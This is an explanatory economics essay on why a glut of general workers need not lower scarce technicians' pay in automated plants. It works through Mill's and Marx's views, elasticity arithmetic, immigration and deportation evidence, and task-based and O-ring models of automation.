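# Why a surplus of general workers need not lower the pay of scarce technical skills in automated workplaces

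## Separate markets for separate skills

In an automated workplace, machines or software do most of the routine work, and people set up, supervise and repair the machines. These workplaces usually employ both general workers and technicians. General workers do jobs that almost any job-seeker could learn in days or weeks, such as loading or cleaning. Technicians have scarce skills that take years to learn. They include robot programmers, industrial electricians and controls engineers, who design and tune the systems that run the machines. When machines displace many general workers, they can create a labour glut, in which more people are able and willing to do a kind of work at the going wage than there are jobs. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about how far a glut in one kind of work lowers pay in another.

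Job-seekers compete directly only with people whose work they could do, either now or after learning it for a short time. A thousand laid-off loaders looking for work make it easier for a factory to replace a loader, but not the one person on the night shift who can find out why a robot has stopped. The common argument that a surplus of workers lowers pay everywhere is therefore flawed, because it depends on employers being able to replace any worker cheaply when many people are out of work.

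A plant might employ 200 general workers at $40,000 a year and 20 technicians at $100,000. The technicians are one-eleventh of the staff and receive a fifth of the $10 million payroll. Their skill premium, the ratio of their pay to general workers' pay, is 2.5.

### How a wage settles

Before hiring another general worker, the plant's manager has to estimate how much that person's output would add to the plant's income, after the cost of extra materials. Economists call this amount the marginal revenue product. It normally falls as the plant hires more general workers, because the manager fills the most useful posts first. Suppose the 200th general worker adds $40,500 a year and the 201st would add $39,500. At a wage of $40,000 the manager would stop at 200, but at $36,000 the manager would hire several more.

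Every employer in the district makes the same calculation, and together their decisions determine the demand for general workers at each wage. The supply is the number of people willing to do the work at each wage. Pay tends towards the level where supply and demand match. If pay is above that level, applicants outnumber jobs and employers find that they can fill posts for less. If it is below, posts stay empty and employers offer more to compete for workers. Pay can be slow to adjust because contracts, custom and minimum-wage laws may hold it up for years, and the surplus then leads more to unemployment than to lower pay.

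How far pay must move depends on elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. If a one per cent fall in the wage leads employers to take on 0.6 per cent more workers, the elasticity of demand is 0.6 (leaving aside the minus sign). If the same fall leads 0.4 per cent of workers to withdraw, the elasticity of supply is 0.4. When extra people arrive, pay has to fall until new hiring and withdrawals together absorb them, which gives a simple rule:

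fall in pay (%) = rise in supply (%) ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

Suppose the plant's district has 10,000 general workers and 1,000 technicians, all employed, and 1,000 newcomers arrive after closures elsewhere. If all the newcomers are general workers, the supply of general workers rises by ten per cent. Because the elasticities above add up to one, general workers' pay then falls by ten per cent, to $36,000. Employers create 600 more jobs, and 400 people stop looking for work. The table applies the same rule to both groups, assuming that they have the same elasticities and that any newcomer who can do technical work does so.

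| Newcomers able to do technical work | General pay | Technicians' pay | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers arrive | $40,000 | $100,000 | 2.50 |
| None of 1,000 | $36,000 | $100,000 | 2.78 |
| 20 of 1,000 | $36,080 | $98,000 | 2.72 |
| 100 of 1,000 | $36,400 | $90,000 | 2.47 |

With 20 qualified newcomers, technicians' pay falls but rises relative to general workers' pay, which falls more. People who disagree about whether a glut "hurts" technicians can both be right about the same district, because one often means pay and the other relative pay. Both groups' pay falls by the same proportion only when about one newcomer in eleven has the skill, which matches technicians' existing share of the workforce. The arithmetic also assumes that demand stays the same. If cheaper general workers change what a technician is worth to an employer, the $100,000 in the second row will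 also rise or fall.

It also matters whether the reward for skill is measured as a percentage or in dollars. Melvin Reder (1962), in *Wage Differentials*, used percentages because he thought they come closer to how people judge the relative well-being of two groups. He also reported the economist Gary Becker's argument that the dollar gap is what matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for training. If both groups in the plant took a ten per cent pay cut, the premium would stay at 2.5, but the gap would shrink from $60,000 to $54,000 and training would repay less of its cost.

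### Mill, Cairnes and the non-competing groups

The idea that skills divide workers into separate markets goes back at least to *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), by the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill. Adam Smith had attributed much of the higher pay of skilled trades to the cost of years of training, which an artisan must later recover with interest. Mill agreed that the difference in pay had to be at least this large to last, since otherwise nobody would learn the trade, but he thought it was often several times larger. Most labouring families could not afford even cheap instruction, or support a learner in the meantime, and their exclusion gave skilled workers what Mill called a "natural monopoly".

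Mill gave the example of watchmakers and makers of optical instruments, some of whom had a delicacy of hand that only long practice gives. Employers could not find enough of them at any price, so their wages were limited only by what buyers would pay for the product. If there had been ten times as many, all would still have found work, but at lower pay. Clerks earned far more than their effort seemed to warrant when few people could read and write, and their pay dropped sharply as literacy spread. Mill concluded that the wages of each class had so far depended on the growth of its own numbers, not on that of the whole population.

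Mill also considered a general surplus of workers. When people far outnumber jobs, he wrote, the workers whom every employer wants "can still exercise a choice", while the rest take what they can get. He was explaining why the most unpleasant work is so often the worst paid, but the remark fits the plant's technicians well enough. He did not expect the separation between classes of workers to last. Wider schooling and looser customs were exposing each class to competition from the class just below it, and he expected this to lower skilled wages.

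The Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes gave the idea its lasting name, "non-competing groups", in an 1874 book, and the encyclopedia entry *Cairnes, John Elliott* suggests that this may be the book's most lasting contribution. (Reder credits the concept itself to Mill.) Cairnes asked what sets the terms on which such groups exchange their products when workers cannot even out the rewards by moving between them. According to Chest of Books' *John Elliott Cairnes Continued*, he answered that the groups trade like separate countries, on terms that depend on reciprocal demand, or how much each group wants of what the other produces. On this account, a surplus of general workers can still affect technicians through what general workers buy and what their labour is worth alongside a technician's, even if no general worker applies for a technician's job.

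### Marx's reserve army

The most important opposing tradition starts with Karl Marx. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he argued that as businesses grow, they spend a rising share of their funds on machinery and a falling share on wages, and so keep creating a surplus of workers they have no immediate use for. Employers draw on this "industrial reserve army" in a boom and shed workers back into it in a slump. Competition from the reserve also forces those in work to accept longer or harder hours, so employers get more labour from the same number of people and leave still more outside. In a chapter on accumulation, Marx concluded that wages in general rise and fall only as the reserve shrinks or grows relative to the number of people in work.

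If that held for each trade separately, the plant's technicians would have little bargaining power. But Marx was writing about the general level of wages, and a few pages later he criticised other economists for confusing it with the forces that distribute workers among industries. When one industry booms, he wrote, its wages rise, workers crowd in, and wages sink back to the average or below it. Here he and Mill differ mainly over speed. Workers can crowd into loading within weeks, but not into controls engineering. Marx also remarked that complaints of a labour shortage can coincide with widespread unemployment because the division of labour ties workers to a single industry.

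Marx's description of the factory in *Capital Volume One* is closer still to the plant. Besides the machine operatives and their attendants, he wrote, there is a "numerically unimportant class of persons", such as engineers, mechanics and joiners, who look after all the machinery and repair it. He called them a superior class of workmen, some with a scientific education and others brought up to a trade, who were distinct from the factory operatives and "merely aggregated" to them. The passage is about their place in the factory, not their pay. But when Marx turned to the people whom machines throw out of work, he wrote that those who survive the contest with machinery flood "all the more easily accessible branches of industry" and drive down the price of labour there. The surplus he described was limited to those branches, which did not include repair work. He also did not expect machine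 building to absorb the displaced workers. In his example, a carpet maker replaces 50 workers at £30 a year with a machine costing £1,500, but only part of the £1,500 goes to the mechanics who built it, since the rest pays for materials and their employer's profit.

Marx did not think that skill gave lasting protection, and he had evidence from James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer. Nasmyth told a commission on trade unions that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting machine tools, which a boy could supervise, and had cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750. This is one employer's account of his own success, and it concerns numbers employed more than wages. Still, it describes a real way for surplus workers to compete with skilled ones without learning engineering. Nasmyth changed the job until people without the skill could do it, which merged two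 markets that had been separate.

### Measuring a glut

Official statistics are good at measuring how many people lack work but much worse at measuring what those people can do. The usual measure is the unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed) that is unemployed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts people as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked.

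The official unemployment rate leaves out underemployment. In October 2026 the Bureau counted 7.1 million unemployed people, 4.8 million who worked part time because they could not get full-time hours, and 1.6 million who wanted a job and had looked within the past year but not in the past month. Together, the three groups equal about 7.9 per cent of the labour force when the last group is added to it, compared with an official rate of 4.1 per cent.

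Applicants per vacancy is the measure closest to what an employer sees, but it is misleading unless someone checks how many applicants are qualified. Suppose a plant advertises one loader's job and one technician's job and receives 150 applications for each. If 140 of the loader applicants could do the job but only two of the technician applicants could, there is a surplus of loaders and a shortage of technicians, even though both jobs drew the same number of applications.

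By any of these measures the United States does not at present have an economy-wide glut of workers. The Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) describes this as the lowest rate since January 2025 and reports that 80.7 per cent of people of prime working age had a job. The rate slightly overstates the strength of the market. It fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), although Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking. One economist quoted by Rainey sees an economy at or near full employment, while another sees a "low hire, low fire" market with few openings for anyone without a job. Hourly pay rose by 3 per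 cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's real pay fell without any general surplus of workers.

Current surpluses of workers are concentrated in particular groups. In October the unemployment rate was 13.9 per cent for teenagers and 6.6 per cent for Black workers. Among people aged 25 and over, it was 5.8 per cent for those who had not finished high school and 2.6 per cent for those with a bachelor's degree. The rate for the least schooled had been 4.3 per cent a month earlier, so one month's figure is weak evidence, but the order of the groups was the same in both months. Schooling is also only a rough guide to scarce skill, since an industrial electrician may have no degree. An economy with 200 people competing for every general job is still hypothetical.

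Under that supposition, what happens to the plant's 20 technicians depends on three questions. The first is whether having more general workers makes a technician more valuable (the two groups are complements) or less valuable (they are substitutes). The second is how quickly a displaced loader could become a technician, and who would pay for the training. The third is where else a technician could work, and how long the plant could run without one, if the two sides fail to agree on pay.

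## How more general workers change the demand for technicians

Suppose that closures elsewhere bring more general workers into the plant's district, while the machines and the number of technicians stay the same. None of the newcomers can do a technician's job, but they can still change what a technician is worth to an employer. If the newcomers keep the line loaded through the night, the person who keeps it running adds more to the plant's income. If they pack by hand what the line would have packed, that person adds less. (When automation itself has displaced the newcomers, the demand for technicians is also moving for that reason.)

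### General workers alongside technicians

Economists usually start with a formula that links output to the number of workers of each kind. If G general workers and T technicians produce an output Y, the standard version is:

Y = [a × G^((s − 1)/s) + b × T^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

Here a and b are constants that reflect how productive each group is. Ten per cent more of both groups gives ten per cent more output, a property called constant returns to scale. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how much employers change the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If s is 1.5 and technicians become one per cent more expensive relative to general workers, employers use 1.5 per cent more general workers for each technician. The formula leaves out machines. In *Immigration and Production Technology* (2012), the economist Ethan Lewis says that most research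 on immigration and pay does much the same, which is safe only if machines raise the value of both groups in the same proportion.

Pay again follows the marginal revenue product, which here depends only on the extra output, because employers can sell it at an unchanging price. For a technician that amount is b × (Y/T)^(1/s). Since T does not change, each one per cent rise in output raises technicians' pay by 1/s per cent. General workers' share of the payroll is 0.8, so ten per cent more of them adds about eight per cent to output. Putting the two steps together gives:

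rise in technicians' pay (%) = (general workers' share of cost ÷ s) × rise in general workers (%)

For a general worker the matching amount is a × (Y/G)^(1/s). Output rises by eight per cent but the number of general workers rises by ten, so output per general worker falls by about two per cent, and:

fall in general workers' pay (%) = (technicians' share of cost ÷ s) × rise in general workers (%)

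If the plant is a scaled-down version of its district and the elasticity of substitution between technicians and general workers (s) is 1.5, a 10 per cent increase in general workers raises technicians' pay by about 5.3 per cent, from $100,000 to $105,300. It lowers general workers' pay by about 1.3 per cent, from $40,000 to $39,500. The skill premium, which is the ratio of technicians' pay to general workers' pay, rises from 2.5 to 2.67.

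The 200 original general workers lose about $533 each and the 20 technicians gain about $5,333 each, so the total loss and the total gain are both roughly $107,000. Because employers compete and returns are constant, the money they save on general workers goes to the technicians, who have become relatively scarce, and not to extra profit. Each technician gains ten times what each general worker loses because there are a tenth as many technicians.

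General pay falls by only 1.3 per cent here, compared with ten per cent in the earlier district example. That example assumed that employers respond weakly to a lower wage. Here they can sell any amount of extra output at the same price, so a small fall is enough for them to hire everyone. The fixed price, together with constant returns and only two kinds of labour, also guarantees that technicians gain whatever the value of s. The formula is therefore not evidence that a surplus of general workers helps technicians, but it can be used to calculate how much they would gain if its assumptions held.

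### Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

The size of the gain depends on s, which economists have estimated mostly for workers with and without a college degree. Those estimates are an imperfect guide to technicians and general workers. Economists usually track the two groups' relative pay and numbers over many years, allow for a trend in employers' demand for graduates, and attribute the remaining change in relative pay to supply.

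Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy's 1992 estimate of 1.41, from national US data, became the standard reference. Lewis compares it with later estimates of 1.62 to 1.84 by Claudia Goldin and Katz, and with David Card's range of 2.44 to 3.85 from a comparison of 124 metropolitan areas. More recent estimates tend to be higher. In 2024, Tomas Havranek and colleagues collected 682 estimates from 77 studies and put the average at about 4 after correcting for journals' preference for certain results.

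Much of the disagreement comes from the trend in demand for graduates. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) used US earnings from 1961 to 2023 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, and found it was about 2.5 up to 1996 and about 6.0 afterwards. A model that assumed steady growth in demand for graduates fitted the early period well, but when extended to 2023 it put their relative pay more than a quarter too high. Their paper, *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, concluded that demand growth had slowed and that employers had become more able to use one group in place of the other.

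The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) makes a different case against low elasticities. If the college-educated went from a third of the workforce to two-thirds, their pay premium would fall by 60 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5 and by 24 per cent with an elasticity of 5. In fact the premium rose as the number of graduates grew. For an elasticity of 1.5 to fit that rise, graduates' productivity relative to other workers would have had to reach 48 times its 1963 level. Total output would then have been about six times its actual level, unless the productivity of everyone else had fallen by 85 per cent. The commentary therefore argues for 5, a value from work by Mark Bils, Barış Kaymak and Kai-Jie Wu.

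The table applies four of these estimates to the plant, with ten per cent more general workers each time.

| Estimate | s | Technicians' pay | General pay | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Murphy | 1.41 | +5.7% | −1.4% | 2.68 |
| Bengali and colleagues, 1961–1996 | 2.5 | +3.2% | −0.8% | 2.60 |
| Cleveland Fed | 5 | +1.6% | −0.4% | 2.55 |
| Bengali and colleagues, 1997–2023 | 6.0 | +1.3% | −0.3% | 2.54 |

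With the newer estimates, technicians' gain is less than a third of what Katz and Murphy's figure gives. The high values of s describe whole economies over decades, long enough for firms, products and methods to change. Within one plant over a few months, a loader can hardly stand in for a controls engineer, so s is probably lower than any figure in the table and the effect on pay larger.

In every market these studies observed, something besides the number of workers also changed. José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín found that the US college premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to a paper quoted in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. They say that, on the usual accounting, this implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that starts in 1914. Mistaking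 such a fall in demand for an effect of supply would give the wrong value of s.

### General workers against the automated line

The two-group formula leaves out general workers who do the same job as the machines. A plant can pack boxes with people or with an automated line that technicians run, and many plants use both. Buyers may also take the extra output only at a lower price. To include both possibilities, let e be the elasticity of substitution between the line and general labour, and let n be the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls by one per cent.

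Suppose that general workers account for 60 per cent of costs in the industry, and that their number rises by ten per cent while the lines stay as they are. Output rises by six per cent. To sell it, firms have to cut the price by 6/n per cent, which reduces what every line earns. But each line now serves a larger output, and its scarcity raises its value by 6/e per cent. The net effect is:

change in the value of the line's output (%) = general workers' share × (1/e − 1/n) × rise in general workers (%)

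The result is positive only if n is larger than e, meaning that buyers respond to a lower price more readily than firms replace machines with people. Cheap general labour takes work from the line, but it also makes the product cheaper, which creates more work for everyone. If buyers would take any amount at the same price, 1/n is zero and the formula becomes the one for technicians above, with e in place of s.

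With e at 1.5, an n of 3 raises the value of the line's output by two per cent, and an n of 1 lowers it by two per cent. Either change is much larger for the technicians. Suppose the plant's line costs $8 million a year, of which $2 million is technicians' pay and $6 million is machine rental. Machine makers sell to many industries, so the rental does not move. Two per cent of $8 million is $160,000, and if technicians are the only scarce part of the line, the 20 of them gain or lose all of it. That is $8,000 each, or eight per cent of their pay. (A small share of cost is also one of Alfred Marshall's four conditions for a group of workers to gain a great deal from being scarce.)

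| e | n | Product price | Line's output | Technicians' pay | General pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | −2% | +2% | +8% | −4.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −4% | 0% | 0% | −6.7% |
| 1.5 | 1 | −6% | −2% | −8% | −8.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 | −4% | −2% | −8% | −5.3% |

In the last row, technicians' pay falls by more than general workers' pay, and the premium shrinks from 2.5 to about 2.43. General workers there are good substitutes for the line, and technicians bear all of its loss. The figures apply only if technicians have no better job to go to. If they do, they would leave before their pay fell that far.

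Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, reach a similar condition by starting with a fall in the price of an occupation's machines. In their model, the occupation's relative pay falls if firms replace workers with machines more readily than buyers respond to lower prices, and rises if buyers respond more. They trace the idea that growing sales can raise pay to John Hicks and Joan Robinson in the early 1930s. They also show that pay differences shrink when workers can move easily between occupations. Loaders cannot quickly become technicians, so the plant is close to the case where these differences are largest.

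The right value of n depends on how widely the surplus spreads. If general workers become plentiful in only one district, its plants can undercut rivals elsewhere and win their customers, so n is large and local technicians probably gain. If general workers become plentiful everywhere, every rival cuts its price too. Sales then grow only as much as the public wants more of the product, which may not be much for soap or tinned food. The same surplus could therefore raise technicians' pay while it is local and lower it once it is widespread.

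The value of e depends on which jobs the newcomers do. It is low for loading and cleaning, which support the line but cannot replace it, and high for hand packing, which is a direct substitute for the line. Plants often have both kinds of work, so the effect on their technicians depends on the balance between them.

### When cheap labour slows automation

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed amount of machinery, but managers have less reason to install machines when general workers' pay falls. Suppose a robot cell that stacks boxes can do the work of three loaders, who cost $40,000 a year each, or $120,000 in total. If the cell costs $115,000 a year in rental, power and technicians' time, the manager installs it. If general pay falls to $38,000, the loaders cost $114,000, so the manager keeps them and does not need technicians to look after a cell.

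In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (2005), Ethan Lewis found this pattern in American factories. Lewis used government surveys from 1988 and 1993, each covering about 10,000 plants in metalworking, machinery, electronics and similar industries. The surveys recorded which of 17 automation technologies each plant used, including robots, automated inspection and automated materials handling. Lewis compared plants across metropolitan areas with different ratios of high-school dropouts to better-educated workers.

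Local industry might attract particular kinds of workers, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Lewis therefore also used the tendency of immigrants to settle where earlier immigrants from the same country already lived, which brought more low-skilled workers to some cities than to others for reasons that had little to do with the factories there. A rise of ten percentage points in the relative supply of less-skilled workers reduced the number of technologies at a typical worker's plant by about half a technology, from an average of about six. The pattern also appeared among plants in the same narrow industry. Some plants in areas with fast-growing supplies of less-skilled labour even gave up automation they already had.

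In the published version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, Lewis (2011) reported that plants in these areas had started with similar plans to automate and then installed significantly less machinery per unit of output. In metal and equipment plants, automation replaced the least skilled workers and complemented those in the middle. Technicians such as industrial electricians probably belong to the middle group, so slower automation would have weakened demand for them. But Lewis measured machinery and broad levels of schooling, not technicians' pay. The study also provides little evidence about controls engineers, because it did not test how automation affects workers with college degrees, a gap Lewis later acknowledged. The surveys are also more than thirty years old, and robots have since become cheaper, so plants would now choose them at wages that once favored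 hand work.

In one extreme case, the change in methods employs all the extra general workers and nobody's pay changes. The 2005 paper sets out a model of this kind, and a simplified version of the plant's district can illustrate it. Suppose each batch of output sells for $700,000. Making it by hand takes 15 general workers and one technician, who together cost $700,000. Making it on an automated line takes five general workers, one technician and $400,000 of machine rental, also $700,000 in total. With 10,000 general workers and 1,000 technicians, the district makes 500 batches by each method.

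When 1,000 more general workers arrive, employers make 600 batches by hand and 400 on the lines. Everyone has a job, and technicians earn the same as before. As long as employers use both methods, both must break even, which happens only if general workers earn $40,000 and technicians earn $100,000. Employers spend $40 million a year less on machine rental because the new workers replace some of the machines. Pay changes only when there are so many or so few general workers that employers stop using one method.

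Lewis later rejected this extreme, because relative pay did respond to the supply of less-skilled workers. The evidence fits partial adjustment better. Lewis calculated that when firms can adjust their machinery, a change in the mix of workers affects relative pay about 40 per cent less than the standard formula implies. For the plant, with s at 1.5, the premium would then rise by about 4 per cent, to 2.6, instead of by 6.7 per cent. Firms can make much of this adjustment within a few years.

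*People and Machines* (Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, 2019) uses immigration to compare US counties between 1860 and 1930, with literacy as the measure of skill. In the early decades, manufacturing machinery complemented unskilled labour more than skilled labour, but around 1890 the relationship began to shift towards skilled workers. An influx of general workers into a mill town in the 1870s could therefore have made it more worthwhile to buy new machines and hire mechanics to keep them running.

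### What happened when general workers arrived or left

Immigration gives economists a rare chance to see the number of general workers change for reasons largely separate from employers' demand. The United States had an exceptional boom in unauthorised immigration from early 2021 to early 2024. According to *The Impacts of Unauthorized Immigration on U.S. Labor and Housing Markets*, which draws on government records of individual immigrants, each arriving worker added about one job to local employment, and local wages did not fall significantly. This is consistent with the two-group formula, under which a one per cent rise in general workers should lower their pay by only about 0.1 per cent, too little to detect statistically. A shift towards less automated methods would produce the same result, so the finding does not show which explanation is right. The average for local wages also does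 not show whether technicians gained.

A deportation programme called Secure Communities provided the opposite experiment. From the end of 2008, the fingerprints that local police took from people they arrested went automatically to federal immigration officials. The government extended the programme county by county until January 2013, by which time it had led to more than 300,000 deportations. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The economy's thirst for data centers is using up workers homebuilders need*, reports a summary of its effects by the accounting firm KPMG. Affected counties built fewer homes, new homes became 12 to 17 per cent more expensive within three years, and construction wages did not rise.

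That summary is almost certainly based on *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2024), which compares counties that joined the programme early with counties that joined later. In the October 2024 version, new-home prices rise by about 18 per cent, so KPMG may have used a later version. Over about four years, an average county of 500,000 people issued permits for roughly 2,600 fewer homes, or more than a year's normal building.

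Skilled workers also lost jobs when less skilled workers left. Two years after the programme began, the average county had lost about 950 immigrants from lower-skilled building jobs such as labouring, roofing and carpentry. US-born workers filled only some of those jobs, leaving a net loss of about 420. Higher-skilled building jobs, which include electricians, plumbers and supervisors, fell by about 1,300, and US workers had held 73 per cent of the lost jobs. In the University of Utah's *What mass deportation means for housing costs*, Troup Howard explains that someone has to frame a house before plumbers and electricians can finish it. For skilled workers, the fall in output outweighed any chance to take over the work of those who had left.

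The figures warrant some caution because three skilled jobs lost for every unskilled one is a large ratio and some of the estimates are imprecise. The programme also spread during the worst housing slump in decades, although comparing counties in the same region removes much of the slump's effect.

The evidence on pay is more complicated than KPMG's summary suggests. Howard and colleagues found that construction wages stayed flat at first and rose by about 2.3 per cent by the third year, a change on the edge of statistical significance. Relative to pay in other industries, construction wages rose by up to 4.6 per cent, mainly because pay elsewhere fell. They found the weak response puzzling because builders had lost workers and were selling homes at higher prices, which gave them a reason and the means to offer more. They suggest that builders may have thought the wage needed to replace everyone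 would be too high, and chose to build less.

Their wage index groups construction workers together, so it cannot show whether electricians' pay fell while labourers' pay rose. Skilled workers' pay may also have hardly needed to fall, because an electrician without houses to wire can look for work on offices or factories. In the plant example, the number of technicians is fixed, so only their pay can adjust. In homebuilding, the number of skilled jobs adjusted instead, which suggests that a surplus of general workers might first create more work for technicians and raise their pay only if technicians are hard to find.

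## How automation creates a surplus and a shortage at once

In the examples so far, the extra general workers came from elsewhere, such as a closed factory or another country. In an automated workplace, automation creates much of the surplus. A manager who installs a packing line lays off packers and, in the same month, advertises for a technician to maintain it. Because automation causes both the surplus and the shortage, the presence of well-paid technicians alongside many applicants for general jobs does not show that one caused the other.

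### Production as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks, such as loading, packing, inspecting and repairing, and work out whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. As machines improve, they take over more of these tasks. Pascual Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, distinguishes two effects on workers. Through displacement, people lose the tasks that machines have taken and compete for the rest. Through productivity, cheaper production lets firms sell more, which creates work in the tasks that people still do. Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds an effect that Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu described in 2019, in which innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as reprogramming a robot in the plant for a new box size.

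Suppose 60 of the plant's 200 general workers pack by hand, which costs $2.4 million a year. Packing machines would cost $1.6 million a year to rent and would need four more technicians, who would cost $400,000 a year in total. The manager installs the machines and saves $400,000 a year, or two per cent of the plant's total costs of $20 million. Because of competition, the plant passes the saving on to buyers, who buy three per cent more of the product. The plant then needs about 144 general workers, down from 200, and 25 technicians, up from 20.

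If the district's 10,000 general workers and 1,000 technicians work in 50 such plants, and all 50 make the change, about 2,800 general workers lose their jobs. At the old rate of pay, the plants are also about 240 technicians short. Sales would have to rise by 43 per cent, not three, to bring back all the general workers. The machines displace as many packers as far better ones would, but they cut costs so little that the productivity effect is much weaker.

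Many displaced packers take work as loaders, cleaners or warehouse staff, and pay in those jobs falls or grows more slowly. David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo which suggests that people displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the pay of less-educated workers. The downward pressure on pay therefore falls mainly on jobs that displaced workers can already do, as Mill expected, rather than on technicians' jobs.

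The packers may also lose a rent, which is pay above what is needed to attract and keep a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation tends to target jobs that pay rents. Employers have the strongest reason to replace workers who cost more than the market requires, so the general workers who end up looking for work often had the best general jobs.

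### The O-ring model

The simplest versions of the task view assume that automating one task does not affect how well people do the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, January 2026) drops that assumption. It builds on a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every step has to go right, one bad step ruins the value of the rest, so Kremer multiplied the qualities of the steps instead of adding them.

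The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how the argument runs. A worker divides a fixed number of hours, h, among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. All the tasks are alike, so the best plan is to give each the same time:

output before automation = (a × h/n)^n

The firm can hand a task to a machine that does it at a fixed quality, q, for a fixed rental. If it hands over k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the n − k that are left:

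output after automation = q^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a technician spends half of each shift recording machine readings and half finding faults, and does both at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the two qualities, 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over the readings at a quality of 0.6, the technician can spend the whole shift on faults. That doubles the quality of the fault-finding to 2, so output rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the software is much worse at readings than the technician was. Output rises as long as the software's quality is above 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this effect the focus mechanism.

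The table applies the same formulas to a job with ten tasks, where the worker did each task at a quality of 1 before automation.

| Tasks in job | Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Break-even machine quality | Output at machine quality 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.0 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

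In the last row, the worker does one task very well, but output is only 0.1 because the qualities of the nine mediocre machines multiply to almost nothing. With machines of quality 0.9, output would be 3.9. A small improvement in the machines can therefore turn a bad investment into a very good one, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. Automating one task also changes the return on automating the next. Once the technician works on faults all day at a quality of 2, the relevant comparison for a fault-finding machine is that quality rather than the earlier one.

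The model probably exaggerates the gain, because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A technician given twice as long to find a fault may be only somewhat more likely to find it. If doubling the time raised quality by 50%, output in the two-task example would fall to 0.9, and the software would need a quality of 0.67 to break even.

### From higher output to higher pay

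A gain in output per worker does not always raise the worker's pay. Suppose a lifting machine lets a loader move twice as many boxes. If 140 other people could do the same job, the manager can still hire at $40,000, and the gain goes to buyers through lower prices or, for a while, to the plant's owners. Lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), also titled *Expertise*, compare a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both direct traffic to prevent collisions, but the median guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. In the slides' account, expertise pays only if its goal has market value and the expertise is scarce.

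Scarcity alone does not guarantee that technicians' pay will hold up, because more productive technicians add to the supply of technical work. If all 1,000 technicians in the district become 20 per cent more productive, employers have the equivalent of 1,200. If the elasticity of demand for technical work is d, each technician's pay is multiplied by 1.2^(1 − 1/d). With d at 2, pay rises from $100,000 to about $109,500. With d at 1 it does not change, and with d at 0.5 it falls to about $83,300. Imas makes the same point about jobs, using the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators, the firm needs only one worker.

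The focus mechanism also stops once no task is left for the worker. Suppose a unit of output is worth $100,000, ignoring machine rental. After the software arrives, the technician in the two-task example is worth $120,000 to the plant, because nobody else can find faults and output would be zero without that task. Then a machine that finds faults at a quality of 1 comes on the market. The plant could now produce 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units without the technician, who therefore adds only $60,000. The technician adds $30,000 if the machine's quality is 1.5, and nothing if it is 2. The technician's value falls as soon as the machine is a realistic fallback, whether or not the plant has bought one. Gans therefore warns that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict when full automation is credible.

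The same reasoning helps explain why general workers lose their jobs first. Imas argues that an employer gains much more from automating the only task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only the first saves a whole salary. If each task costs $10 million to automate, the employer will pay for the one that removes the job. Warehouse jobs such as picking, packing and moving pallets consist of a few tasks, so Imas thinks people should worry about them more than about management consulting, which combines seven or eight. A technician's job is closer to the consultant's. But one reader of the essay pointed out that a job with many tasks could then disappear abruptly, because firms would wait until others had automated nearly all of it, then pay to automate the rest.

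### Which tasks the machines take

The O-ring model treats all tasks as equally hard, so it leaves out who else could do the tasks that remain after automation. Autor and Thompson built their model around that question. Each task has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and workers can do any task up to their own level. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, so only people who can do its hardest task can enter. Every occupation also includes generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, which almost anyone can do but the machines in the model cannot. Automation begins with the easiest skilled tasks and moves up to harder ones.

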